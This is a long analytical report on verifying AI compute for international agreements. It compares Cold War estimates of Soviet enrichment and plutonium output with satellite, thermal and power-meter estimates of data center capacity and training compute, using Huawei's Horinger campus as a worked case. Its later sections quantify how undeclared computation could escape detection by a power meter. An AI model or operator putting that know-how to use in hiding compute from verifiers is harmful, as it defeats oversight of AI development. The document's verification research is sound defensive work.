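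The change began at the plant Reeves had studied. According to Podvig, a pilot facility with about 2,400 centrifuges started up there in 1957, and a full-scale one opened in stages between 1964 and 1966, adding about 0.72 million SWU a year. That raised the site's capacity by some 40 percent. If the new machines needed a twentieth to a thirtieth of 3,000 kilowatt-hours per SWU, they drew only 8 to 12 MW. Reeves's margin of error for the same site was 150 MW. The early centrifuges were probably less efficient than later ones, but even at five times that consumption, the expansion's power use would have fallen within the margin of error.

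American intelligence was slow to recognize the Soviet use of centrifuges. NonPro Archive's *Soviet Nuclear Program* (2023) describes a top-secret assessment from September 1969 that mentioned Soviet centrifuge experiments only as speculation. By then, industrial centrifuges had been running in the Urals for about five years. In 1971 those at Reeves's plant had a capacity of 4.9 million SWU a year, more than five times the entire site's capacity at the end of 1957.

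An analyst looking at an AI data center is in a similar position. The load is large and fairly steady, like a diffusion plant's, and it may have its own power lines. But the energy chips use per operation changes with each generation, much as the electricity per SWU changed with the machines. A foreign state that secretly developed a much more efficient chip could do more computing without drawing more power.

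### Heat from a reactor

Plutonium forms in a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. The splitting atoms that supply these neutrons also produce the reactor's heat, so its thermal power is a good guide to its plutonium output. As a rule of thumb, a reactor built to make plutonium produces a little under one gram a day for each megawatt of thermal power.

In September 1958, at a conference in Geneva, the Soviet delegation showed a film about a new nuclear power station but would say only that it was in Siberia. American analysts soon matched the film to U-2 photographs of a site near Tomsk. The Soviets had said that each reactor would generate 100 MW of electricity at an efficiency of 22 percent, which implies about 450 MW of heat. Lowenhaupt's *Somewhere in Siberia* explains why the analysts did not believe this claim.

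The film showed four cooling towers, one of them apparently a spare. They resembled the towers at a coal-fired plant in Tomsk, which Russian technical publications indicated could each remove 200 to 220 MW of heat, so three would remove about 600 MW. Reeves then searched his Soviet engineering books and journals for the turbines in the film, and he and a colleague matched them to a published model down to the bolts. Each ran on low-pressure steam and produced about 32 MW of electricity, so three would produce roughly the advertised 100 MW. Adding that 100 MW to the 600 MW removed by the towers gave a reactor output of 700 MW of heat and a station efficiency of 14 percent.

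The U-2 photographs also showed a pipe through which the plant could discharge its cooling water. If the operators recirculated the water, the reactor ran at 700 MW. If they used fresh water and discharged it hot, the reactor could run at 1,700 MW, with the extra 1,000 MW leaving in the water. In both cases the station generated 100 MW of electricity and the cooling towers gave off 600 MW of heat, so even a perfect measurement of the towers would have left the plutonium output uncertain by a factor of 2.4.

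Podvig's later figures suggest that the higher setting was closer to Soviet practice. He estimates that later graphite reactors, including three at the same site, each made about 500 kilograms of plutonium a year. By the rule of thumb, 700 MW would yield at most about 250 kilograms in a year of continuous operation, while 1,700 MW could yield 500 even with shutdowns for maintenance. Measurements of a data center's heat could also miss some of it, since it might leave in river water or in pipes that warm nearby buildings.

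Heat is more reliable for showing whether a reactor is running at all. Stanford HAI's *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024) describes a project in which analysts combined thermal and ordinary satellite images with public information and concluded that a dormant North Korean reactor had probably restarted.

### Krypton in the air

The United States and Britain estimated Soviet plutonium production from krypton-85 in the air, in a program that ran until 1958 (Schoeppner 2018, *Remote detection of undeclared reprocessing*). This radioactive gas forms when uranium atoms split, and it escapes when a reprocessing plant chops up used reactor fuel and dissolves it in acid to extract the plutonium. It hardly reacts with anything and does not wash out in rain, and half of it remains after 10.8 years. The two countries tested the idea in 1949 with releases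 from Hanford, an American plutonium plant. British Canberra aircraft later flew over Soviet territory, usually above six kilometers, and compressed air into bottles for analysis at home. The gas was thoroughly mixed at that height, so the samples reflected accumulated production and not just the latest plume.

In the 1980s, independent American scientists used published measurements of krypton-85 across the Northern Hemisphere to estimate everything the Soviet Union had produced. They corrected for radioactive decay and subtracted the share from known American production. The arithmetic is essentially:

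Soviet plutonium = (total krypton-85 released − American krypton-85) ÷ krypton-85 per kilogram of plutonium

The last quantity depends on the fuel. Schoeppner gives about 17 terabecquerels (trillions of radioactive decays per second) per kilogram of plutonium for fuel from a heavy-water reactor making weapon-grade material, and at least 32 for typical power-station fuel. So 1,700 terabecquerels would mean 100 kilograms of plutonium from the first kind of fuel but no more than 53 from the second. Mistaking one fuel for the other would be a serious error, but a small one compared with the factor of 20 to 30 that separated centrifuges from diffusion.

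Such estimates still can't be checked against an official total. Diakov (2011), in *The History of Plutonium Production in Russia*, notes that neither the Soviet Union nor Russia declared how much plutonium it had made, and that outside estimates based on the reactors' presumed power histories are uncertain. Podvig uses a figure of about 145 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium.

Krypton is harder to use today because decades of reprocessing have raised the background level. Schoeppner calculates that inspectors would need about 50 air samples a day from random places to be 90 percent sure of detecting significant secret reprocessing in an area the size of China. Monitors downwind of a known plant could verify that it had shut down, but shifting winds would make its output hard to measure.

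Still, krypton had two advantages over a data center's emissions. A fresh plume was good evidence of reprocessing in particular, whereas a chip gives off the same kind of heat whether it is training a model, running a trained model or forecasting the weather. And because the gas lingered for years, scientists in the 1980s could estimate production from the 1950s. A data center's heat disperses within hours, so a verifier who did not measure it during a training run cannot sample it later.

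## How well can outsiders estimate the computing capacity of an AI data center?

An analyst can buy a satellite picture of an AI data center and count the fans on its roof, whereas Charles Reeves needed five months to work out the power supply of one Soviet plant from a photograph of a control room. The fans are part of the cooling equipment, which is large, usually stands outdoors and comes in standard models with published ratings. The number and size of these machines indicate how much power the chips inside could use. Epoch AI has built the most detailed public method on this idea and has published enough about its mistakes to show where the method is weak.

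### Finding the building

Epoch AI looks for three features that together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory. Cooling equipment appears as rectangular units with fans on top, either on the roof or around the walls. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in rows beside the building. A nearby substation normally brings in power from the grid. American substations are open gray lots full of transformers and cables, but Chinese substations are often enclosed in a building, with only the cables visible.

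The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that a big hall with nothing but trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. Images with 50-centimeter pixels show most of these features, but counting the fans on each cooling unit requires pixels of about 30 centimeters.

These features are better for confirming a suspected AI data center than for searching a whole country for one. Epoch AI learned from the New York Times that Amazon had data centers in Mississippi. Its analysts knew the county, so they scanned satellite images until they saw a large area of freshly cleared land, then matched the buildings on it to an Amazon site they knew in Indiana. The Federation thinks that without such a tip, even very large data centers may look too generic to pick out. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that satellites can tell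 an AI data center from an ordinary one, although very dense cooling is a strong hint.

Once analysts know where to look, they can date construction well from satellite images. In October 2024 Khazna, a company that builds data centers in the Middle East, announced that it had broken ground on a 100 MW site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. A free satellite image from the day before, with pixels ten meters across, showed the outline of the site. The following April the company said the steel structures were complete. But an image the Federation's analyst had from 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and later images showed the steel nearing completion only around August.

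Khazna may have meant something different by "steel structures". It had also originally promised to open by the third quarter of 2025, but in the April announcement it moved completion of the first phase to December 2026. A government might also exaggerate or understate its progress, and dated pictures would be better evidence than its announcements.

### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and looked for relationships between what a camera can see and how much heat each unit removes. The visible features are the number of fans, their diameter and the floor area of the unit. The estimate for a building is then:

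IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead is a number somewhat above one, because the cooling must also remove heat from lighting and power supplies.

A Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch AI's model estimates their total cooling capacity at 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit document lists the towers' nominal water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute. The industry's standard conversion is 4,396 watts of heat removed for every three gallons per minute, so that flow corresponds to 211.7 MW. If the overhead were 1.1, the building could support about 191 MW of IT power.

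The two figures agree to within 1 percent, but both are ratings of the same equipment and don't show how much heat the building gives off. Operators install enough cooling for the hottest days, and Epoch AI estimates that average power consumption at the sites it tracks is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity.

Epoch AI has obtained the true cooling capacity for only two sites, and its model's estimates almost exactly matched both. Elsewhere it compared the model with less direct evidence, such as the IT power implied by a known number of chips, and the estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of the reference figures. These results probably overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI adjusted it after seeing some of the reference data. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a cooling unit's real capacity could be as much as double the prediction or as little as half, depending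 on how the operator runs it.

Epoch AI gives its usual margin of error as a factor of 1.4, so an estimate of 100 MW would mean a true value between 71 and 140 MW. The true value would fall outside that range one time in five. Most sites in the database are American, so the errors may be larger in countries where the equipment is less familiar.

The worst mistakes come from misidentifying the equipment. When Epoch AI applied its cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, it got 1.5 gigawatts (GW) because the units were actually air-cooled condensers. Epoch AI noticed the mistake because that figure was unrealistic for a building of that size, but an error that only doubled a plausible estimate might have gone unnoticed. The model also doesn't work on buildings with no visible cooling equipment to count. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, yet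 one such data center can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips get packed more densely.

Electrical equipment can provide a second estimate. Epoch AI's calculations for Colossus, the first of the Memphis data centers built by xAI (now SpaceXAI), ranged from about 200 to 500 MW. The Federation's analyst looked at the substations instead. The local utility had published a satellite picture labeling an existing substation as 8 MW and the site of a future one as 150 MW. A third substation, visible later, was about as big as the second, so it probably supplied about 150 MW too. In May 2025 the utility confirmed that the company was receiving 150 MW and had requested another 150. The comparison worked well, but only because the utility had already published the capacity of one of the two similar substations.

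Imagery also revealed a violation at Colossus. The company had permits for 15 gas turbines, but photographs taken from a hired aircraft showed 35. After complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October 2025 showed 12. Limits on large outdoor objects are relatively easy to check from above, but the roof hides the chips, so a limit on them is much harder to check.

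Combining several kinds of evidence can narrow the range considerably. Epoch AI had six estimates of total facility power for each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Some came from its own models and others from direct reports of the site's power capacity. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. An analyst studying a secretive country would have fewer documents to compare.

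### From megawatts to chips

Sometimes a company reveals which chips it has installed and how many. Epoch AI then calculates the IT power from the chips, which it considers more trustworthy than counting cooling units. Usually it has to work in the other direction:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

For an H100, the two overheads are 1.82 for the other equipment inside the servers and 1.14 for equipment outside them, so 100 MW could support about 69,000 chips.

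Satellite images do not show which chip to use in the formula, so Epoch AI infers it from the site's owner, its opening date and estimates of what the owner had been buying, allowing about three months between sale and installation. For a Microsoft building that opened by the second quarter of 2025, it would assume Nvidia's B200. For a Google building operating in early 2026, it would assume a mixture of two generations of Google's own chips. The evidence is partly circular, because some of Epoch AI's estimates of who owns which chips come from its own studies of data centers. Epoch AI tries to avoid this problem by using only the estimates that don't depend on those studies.

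The AI hardware researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about a data center's power consumption or the number and type of its chips. Epoch AI's results since then are fairly good evidence against this claim for power capacity, but much weaker evidence against it for chips. The Federation suggests that pictures taken before the roof goes on might show how many rows of racks the builders have planned. Those pictures would show the space available for servers, but not what the operator later installed there.

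### Huawei's campus at Horinger

Epoch AI used satellite pictures and public sources to estimate the computing capacity of a Huawei campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia (Cottier and Bye, 2026, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*). The study shows how such estimates are made in a country that publishes less. Huawei is China's largest developer of AI chips, and the campus is probably one of the country's largest AI data centers.

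The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. In the north zone, one roof had three cooling towers and several small chillers, another had no visible cooling, and nothing changed for at least six months. Cottier and Bye excluded this zone because modern AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power in a given space as the industry average, and so would need more cooling than was visible. The decision is reasonable, though it assumes that Huawei doesn't hide its cooling the way Amazon does in its standard buildings. The other two zones had four apparently complete buildings with dense cooling, enough for 286 MW of IT power. Huawei's own documents indicate that the campus has servers designed mainly for training and running large models.

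Three of the four buildings showed signs of operation. Epoch AI saw turning fans on all three, which were visible because satellites record different colors at slightly different moments, so moving blades produce colored ghost images. Vapor also appeared above some of the cooling towers. The fourth building looked finished, but a local government announcement from September 2026 implied that it was not yet operating. Epoch AI allowed three months for installing servers and expected the building to open in December.

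The dates are approximate. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the second building was not fully operating on March 5, 2026, but was by May 12. The third started sometime between May 12 and August 18, a 14-week window that is as long as many large training runs.

The four buildings could use 286 MW if every rack were full. Epoch AI multiplied this by 76 percent, the reported rack occupancy rate in the Horinger New Area, the wider district around the campus. The result was 216 MW for all four buildings and 170 MW for the three in operation. If those three were full, the estimate of their computing capacity would rise by nearly a third. Satellites can't show how many racks are full, because the roof hides them.

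The whole estimate mixes several kinds of evidence:

| Step | Estimate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling capacity suited to AI | 286 MW of IT power in four buildings | Satellite images and the cooling model |
| Buildings in operation | Three | Satellite images, with a government announcement about the fourth |
| Racks in use | About 76 percent | Reported rate for the district |
| Chips in operation | 105,000 Ascend 910C and 8,000 Ascend 910B | IT power, combined with estimates of Huawei's chip sales |
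| Speed of each 910C | 0.76 of an H100 | Huawei's disclosures |
| Computing capacity | 81,000 H100-equivalents | Calculation from the steps above |

Cottier and Bye assumed that chips were deployed about four months after they were sold. Huawei was selling two models when the first building opened, so they assigned it a mixture and filled the other two buildings with the newer 910C. To check that Huawei could have supplied that many, they estimated that it had sold 907,000 of the newer chips by the end of March 2026, of which Horinger would have taken about 11 percent. This makes their answer plausible, but the test is weak because it relies on the same sales estimates they used to choose the chips.

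The 90 percent interval for the estimated computing capacity runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, so the top is almost four times the bottom. Error in the power estimate explains only part of this range. If power errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, they alone would produce a 90 percent interval of roughly 53,000 to 125,000. The rest must come from uncertainty about the chips and how many racks they fill.

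Assuming the wrong chip would have caused a larger error than miscounting the fans. Horinger uses about 2,100 watts for each H100-equivalent, while SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 uses about 850. An analyst who measured Horinger's 170 MW perfectly but assumed that its chips were as efficient as Colossus 2's would have estimated 200,000 H100-equivalents, two and a half times too many. American export controls make that assumption unlikely for a site that Huawei runs with its own chips. But if Huawei secretly introduced a much better chip, an estimate based on its known chips would be too low, as happened with the Soviet centrifuges.

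Analysts can be less confident about the chips when they don't know who owns them. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates 221 MW and 123,000 H100-equivalents for another campus in Inner Mongolia, which would make it larger than Horinger. Epoch AI thinks the chips may belong to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and assumes they are Ascend 910Cs. Its evidence for the site is satellite images, the cooling model and general information about chips, with no disclosures from the company. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, on the data center of that name, also draws on company statements and drone pictures. A foreign analyst could hardly fly drones over Inner Mongolia.

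### Heat seen from orbit

Epoch AI could tell that the buildings at Horinger were running because ordinary satellite images happened to show turning fans and vapor. A thermal camera records infrared radiation from warm surfaces, so analysts can use it to look for activity at night or when no fans or vapor are visible. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a working data center might also stand out because its temperature stays nearly constant through the day.

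The British company SatVu (2025) published a thermal image of a large bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, with pixels 3.5 meters across. Heat from the rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards distinguished the active parts of the site from the dormant ones. SatVu sells such images, and it did not publish electricity records to confirm the reading. But the principle that heat can show which equipment is running is sound. SatVu's *Hot or Not* describes a later image of an American gas plant in which analysts traced the heat to individual pieces of equipment and concluded that one production line was running.

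Thermal images are especially useful for finding out when a building starts operating. The first two buildings at Stargate Abilene officially became operational on September 30, 2025, but an industry database listed them as running two months earlier. SynMax, a company that sells satellite and drone analysis, flew a thermal drone over the site and found that all the cooling equipment was warm. It called this "definitive evidence of live AI workloads" on a particular model of Nvidia chip, but the heat showed only that the buildings were running. A bitcoin mine's chillers get warm in the same way, so SynMax must have known about the chips and their purpose from other sources.

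Resolution used to be the main obstacle. Thermal images from the American Landsat-8 satellite have a resolution of only 100 meters, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026). Each pixel covers as much ground as 816 pixels in the Rockdale image, so it would blend a data hall with the parking lot beside it. SatVu's HotSat-2, launched in March 2026, produces images as sharp as the Rockdale one. One of the 5.5-meter fans in Omaha would cover about two of its pixels, which may be enough to show which cooling towers are in use.

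Frequent thermal coverage is still hard to get. Landsat captures surface temperatures at a given place every 16 days, according to *HeatMat* (2026), a study of urban heat. That allows five or six images during a three-month training run, and fewer if the sky is cloudy, because clouds block infrared as well as visible light. Radar satellites can follow construction through cloud, but they detect shapes, not heat. SatVu plans a group of satellites that would pass over a site up to 20 times a day, but it is still far from that. Its first satellite worked only briefly, and the Rockdale image dates from before its camera failed, according to Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*. In December 2026 the company released the first images from its third satellite, according to SatNews' *SatVu Releases HotSat-3 First Light Images as Thermal Demand Rises* (2026).

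Even a perfect thermal image would give a poor estimate of a data center's electricity use, because it shows surface temperatures, while most of the heat leaves in moving air or water vapor. A cooling tower that removes 100 MW of heat by evaporation turns about 40 liters of water into vapor every second, and its surfaces need not get much hotter than the surrounding air. An air-cooled chiller removing the same amount of heat could look quite different in the image.

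HotSat-2 also records only shorter infrared wavelengths. Teague and colleagues explain that measuring the sea's absolute temperature requires two longer-wave bands, which together allow a correction for moisture in the atmosphere. Lacking those bands should matter less for deciding whether a chiller is on, since an analyst can compare the chiller with its neighbors in the same picture.

### What the count leaves out

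Analysts can combine estimates for individual campuses into an estimate for a country only if they have found most of the country's sites. By December 2026 Epoch AI's database covered 96 data centers with a combined 15.1 GW of IT power. Epoch AI estimated on December 3 that they contained 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. The interval is wide partly because the world total is itself an estimate, based on chip sales.

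Sales records can show how much computing capacity has not been located, but not where it is. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) used earlier data in which Epoch AI had located 15 percent of 20.2 million AI chips but traced 15.7 million, or 78 percent, to the companies that owned them. The share located has probably grown a great deal since then, although the 15 percent is not quite comparable with the newer figure, because it counts chips rather than computing capacity.

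Most of the computing capacity missing from Epoch AI's data could be at sites that no one is hiding. Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites, especially American ones, and generally leaves out sites that opened before 2024. It acknowledges that many data centers below 100 MW could together have significant computing capacity. Sites that a government had hidden would be even harder to find.

Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) report in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that published estimates of China's data center capacity differ by a factor of 15. Several of the largest landlords have never listed on a stock exchange, and ByteDance, the largest tenant, is private and rents nearly all its space. Their own count, for the research company SemiAnalysis, is more than 24 GW at over 1,000 facilities. SemiAnalysis sells the underlying data, so outsiders can't easily check the count. Any such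 count is also hard to keep current, because Chinese builders routinely finish a 100 MW facility in less than a year.

The 24 GW includes data centers of every kind, and many have empty space. If all of it powered AI chips at Horinger's efficiency, China would have about 11 million H100-equivalents. By Cottier and Bye's figures, Huawei had sold only about 1.5 million Ascend 910B and 910C chips by the end of March 2026, each of them slower than an H100. Chinese companies also have Nvidia chips and other models, but far too few to make up the difference. Anyone who estimated China's AI capacity from its buildings alone would get a figure several times too high.

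## Can power consumption show how much computation was done?

Satellite images don't show how long a data center's chips ran or how hard they worked, so an analyst who wants a total in FLOP has to guess both. Take Huawei's Horinger campus, whose capacity Cottier and Bye put at 81,000 H100-equivalents. If the whole campus spent 90 days on one training run at 35 percent of its peak rate, the total would be:

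81,000 × (1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second) × 0.35 × (7.8 × 10⁶ seconds) = 4.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

A run of that size would be large but no longer exceptional. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model in its database above 10²⁶ FLOP, and its trend implied about 30 such models by the start of 2027. The run itself is hypothetical, and the 90 days and the 35 percent are illustrative assumptions. Other assumptions would be just as defensible:

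| Quantity | Range | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents | 3.9-fold |
| Fraction of peak achieved | 20 to 50 percent | 2.5-fold |
| Length of the run | 30 to 180 days | 6-fold |
| Share of the site used | 20 to 100 percent | 5-fold |

Only the capacity range comes from a published estimate, Cottier and Bye's 90 percent interval. The total varies about 300-fold, from 7.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP with every quantity at its lowest to 2.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP with every quantity at its highest. The low total is below the European Union's threshold, and the high total is more than twice the figure reported for GPT-6 Astra.

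Combining the extremes of every range overstates the likely spread. If each range is a 90 percent interval, and the errors are independent and follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the combined interval runs from roughly 3 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a factor of about 18. The original estimate is near the top of that interval because it assumed that the run used the whole campus.

Even an 18-fold range may be too narrow. When training time and hardware are largely guesswork, Epoch AI typically labels its estimate "speculative", which means the 90 percent interval extends by a factor of 31 in either direction. Its estimate for GPT-4 has that label, although GPT-4 is one of the most studied models in the world.

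The two widest ranges, for the length of the run and the share of the site, have little to do with the hardware. Training runs have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, though Epoch AI thinks runs much longer than a year are unlikely. An estimate of the site's capacity can also go out of date during a long run. Epoch AI puts Horinger at 41,000 H100-equivalents in mid-May 2026 and 81,000 by August 18, so a 90-day run that ended on August 18 would have begun with about half the final capacity.

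Even a perfect analysis of a site may not reveal who uses it or how much of it they use, because rental agreements are often secret. A developer can also spread one run over several sites, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI with GPT-4.5. In that case, the total for any one site would be lower than the total for the run.

### A fraction of which peak?

Real runs can fall outside even the wide range of 20 to 50 percent of peak. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pretraining run (the long first stage of training) on Nvidia's B300 chips that reached 21 percent of their 16-bit peak while running steadily. Slow periods after restarts brought the average down to 18 percent. Epoch AI has estimates of this fraction for only 22 of the models in its database, so there are few other runs to compare it with.

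A percentage of peak also means little without the number format. An H100 working at 40 percent of its 16-bit peak is at only 20 percent of its 8-bit peak. The Horinger calculation uses the 8-bit peak because, as far as Epoch AI knows, most of the largest training runs now use 8-bit numbers. If Huawei's engineers trained with 16-bit numbers, for which the peak rate is half as high, the same 35 percent of peak would give only 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

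Some researchers now train models with 4-bit numbers. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) still reports the speed of this training as a percentage of the 16-bit peak. That percentage is useful for comparing training speeds, but it doesn't show how busy the 4-bit circuits are.

### Dividing energy by energy per operation

An electricity meter would remove some of this guesswork. It records the energy that the chips actually used, so the analyst needn't guess how much of the time they stood idle. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest counting operations this way, by metering the chips' power and multiplying it by their energy efficiency. The same calculation can be written as a division:

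operations = energy used ÷ energy per operation

If Horinger's computing equipment drew its full 170 MW for 90 days, it would use 367 million kilowatt-hours, or 1.3 × 10¹⁵ joules. For 4.4 × 10²⁶ operations, that is about 3.0 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. If the chips drew the same power but reached only 20 percent of their peak rate, each operation would use 5.3 picojoules, and at 50 percent it would use 2.1. Converting metered energy into a number of operations therefore requires a figure for energy per operation, which is uncertain because the fraction of peak is uncertain. Analysts studying the Soviet enrichment plants faced the same difficulty, since they could estimate the electricity well but had to assume the machines' efficiency.

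In ordinary training, power follows the amount of arithmetic quite closely. Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*, tested this with almost 3,000 training runs on six types of chip, using one chip at a time. For each type, power rose roughly in a straight line with the rate of useful arithmetic, and that line predicted power with an average error of about 10 percent. Fitting a separate line for each number format and batch size (the number of text samples a chip processes together) cut the error to about 1 percent.

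A verifier would have to use those lines in reverse, estimating arithmetic from power, which magnifies the errors. With a batch size of one, the chips reached less than 1.3 percent of their peak rate but drew about 60 percent as much power as they did with a batch of 128. Nearly the whole range of useful arithmetic therefore corresponds to the top 40 percent of the power range, and a 10 percent error in power spans a quarter of that band.

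Nvidia's L4, a small chip for running trained models, is an extreme case. Enskat and Wiesner could predict its power to within 3.5 percent with a single straight line. But the chip always drew close to its 72-watt limit, so a meter reading would reveal very little about what it was doing.

The meter also records electricity used for arithmetic that the usual formula for training compute leaves out. Engineers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later. If the chips repeat the entire forward pass, they do about eight operations per parameter per token, a third more than the six the formula counts.

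### What an operation costs

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, examined how much a power meter leaves open when the verifier cannot rely on the operator's cooperation. They start from a simple model of a chip:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

The overhead is the power that the chip would draw without doing any arithmetic, for example because current leaks through its transistors. The energy per operation goes mostly into charging and discharging tiny circuits as bits switch between 0 and 1. It depends on four things:

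- **The number format.** Multiplying two 32-bit numbers engages much more circuitry than multiplying two 8-bit numbers.
- **The data.** A circuit that receives the same bits again and again switches very little, so multiplying zeros is cheap.
- **Where the data is stored.** Fetching a number from distant memory takes more energy than fetching it from memory beside the arithmetic circuits.
- **The voltage.** Switching energy rises with the square of the voltage.

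Clock speed has no direct effect on the energy per operation, because a chip that runs twice as fast at the same voltage does twice the work for twice the switching power. But faster clocks usually need higher voltages. Kimpson and colleagues estimate that the normal range of voltages changes the energy per operation by a factor of about 1.5.

They measured the other three effects on an Nvidia A100, the predecessor of the H100. The chip multiplied large square matrices (tables of numbers) in 60 combinations of number format, data and memory use. The combination that used the least energy, 8-bit zeros, took 0.786 picojoules per operation. The one that used the most took 19.5 picojoules, about 25 times as much, with 32-bit numbers chosen to flip as many input bits as possible at every step. The number format alone accounted for a factor of 13.5 and the data for a factor of 1.88. Memory use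 changed the energy per operation by only 4 percent, but it would matter more for work that spends most of its time fetching data.

The effect of the data is the least intuitive of these, but other experiments support it. Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, found that an A100's power could vary by up to 67 percent when only the values in the matrices changed. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reports that in that experiment the chip drew 67 percent more power with random values than with identical ones and ran 4 percent slower, so each operation used about 74 percent more energy. It also cites later experiments by Gregersen and colleagues, who found changes in power approaching 40 percent.

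Knowing the number format narrows the 25-fold range to about twofold. With 16-bit numbers, the A100 used 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation, so one kilowatt-hour could power anywhere from 1.6 to 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations. Even a perfect meter would give the same reading for both totals.

### How much a meter reading leaves open

Kimpson and colleagues measure this ambiguity with a number, beta (β). In their scenario, an operator declares an amount of computation and a verifier meters the chip's power. Beta is the largest amount of undeclared computation that the verifier cannot rule out from the reading, as a fraction of what the chip could do at its peak rate over the whole period. If beta were zero, the verifier could rule out any undeclared computation.

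Two limits apply to the additional computation. There must be enough energy for it that the declared work might not have used, and the chip must have had time to do it. Beta is the smaller of the two:

energy limit = u × (H − L) ÷ M + Q ÷ (M × R)

time limit = (1 − u) × g

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for the A100 |
|---|---|---|
| u | Declared work, as a fraction of what the chip could do at peak | Whatever makes beta largest |
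| H and L | Highest and lowest energy per operation of the declared work | 2.19 and 1.10 picojoules |
| M | Lowest energy per additional operation | 0.51 picojoules |
| Q | Uncertainty in the overhead | 41.2 watts |
| R | Peak rate in the declared format | 312 trillion operations per second |
| g | Peak rate in the additional work's format, divided by R | 2 |

The first part of the energy limit comes from uncertainty about how much energy the declared work uses. A verifier has to accept any reading that this work could have produced, up to 2.19 picojoules per operation. If the work used only 1.10 picojoules per operation, the remaining 1.09 would be unaccounted for. That is enough energy for 2.14 additional operations for each declared one, at 0.51 picojoules each.

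M is lower than the 0.786 picojoules measured for 8-bit zeros because M includes only the extra energy that an added operation uses. It leaves out the chip's overhead, which the chip draws with or without that operation.

The second part of the energy limit does the same for the overhead. With no declared work, the A100 drew between about 60 and 101 watts, depending on what it had just been doing. The 41.2-watt difference could power another 81 trillion operations per second, or 26% of the peak rate.

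Under the time limit, if the declared work takes a fraction u of the period at the chip's peak rate, only 1 − u of the period is left for anything else. The factor g is 2 because the A100's peak rate for 8-bit operations is twice its peak rate for 16-bit ones.

More declared work raises the energy limit but lowers the time limit, so beta is largest where they meet. That happens when u is 0.42:

energy limit = 0.42 × 2.14 + 0.26 = 1.16

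time limit = 0.58 × 2 = 1.16

In the worst case, beta is therefore 1.16. The declared computation is 0.42 of the chip's capacity, but a total of 1.58, nearly four times as much, could produce the same meter reading. The total can exceed the chip's 16-bit capacity because the additional operations are 8-bit. If the verifier could assume that any additional work also used 16-bit numbers, as serious training very likely would, beta would fall to 0.66.

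### Tests on a real chip

The worst case, like the 300-fold range for Horinger, puts every uncertain quantity at its extreme at once, and a real chip may be unable to reach all the extremes together. To test how much of the ambiguity was real, Kimpson and colleagues compared pairs of ten-second runs on another A100. Both runs in a pair included the same declared work, but one also included extra computation. They counted the extra computation as undetected if the total energy stayed within the normal variation of the run without it.

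When the declared work took up 10 percent of the chip's capacity, the two runs used 1,291 and 1,279 joules, a difference of less than 1 percent, but one did 2.9 times as many operations as the other. The largest amount of additional work that passed the test was 0.41 of the chip's capacity, with declared work at about 0.22. The true ambiguity for this chip is therefore at least 0.41, and the paper's formula gives an upper bound of 1.16 under the conditions measured.

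The additional operations in these runs used about 0.54 picojoules each, close to the energy needed to multiply zeros, which does no useful work. The experiment is strong evidence that operations cannot be counted with a power meter. It is weaker evidence that the same amount of useful training could have gone unnoticed, because useful work tends to take more energy per operation.

### What narrows the range

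Beta falls as the verifier gains more information or can justify more assumptions. Kimpson and colleagues calculated the worst case for a series of steps, each of which keeps everything granted before it:

| What the verifier has | Beta |
|---|---|
| A trusted meter, and confirmation that the declared work used 16-bit numbers | 1.16 |
| Energy measurements from running the declared work again on its own chips, under known operating conditions | 0.34 |
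| Grounds to assume that additional work costs at least as much energy as a tested part of a language model | 0.071 |
| Grounds to rule out the overhead of a chip that has been standing cold | 0.059 |

Rerunning the declared work lets the verifier measure how much energy it actually uses, which narrows the gap between H and L from 1.09 picojoules to the difference between the two parties' chips. Kimpson and colleagues assume a gap of 0.05. This is plausible for identical chips, since measurements on three more A100s were within 2 to 3 percent of the first. With a gap of 0.2, which might be more realistic for chips from different manufacturers, beta would be about 0.54.

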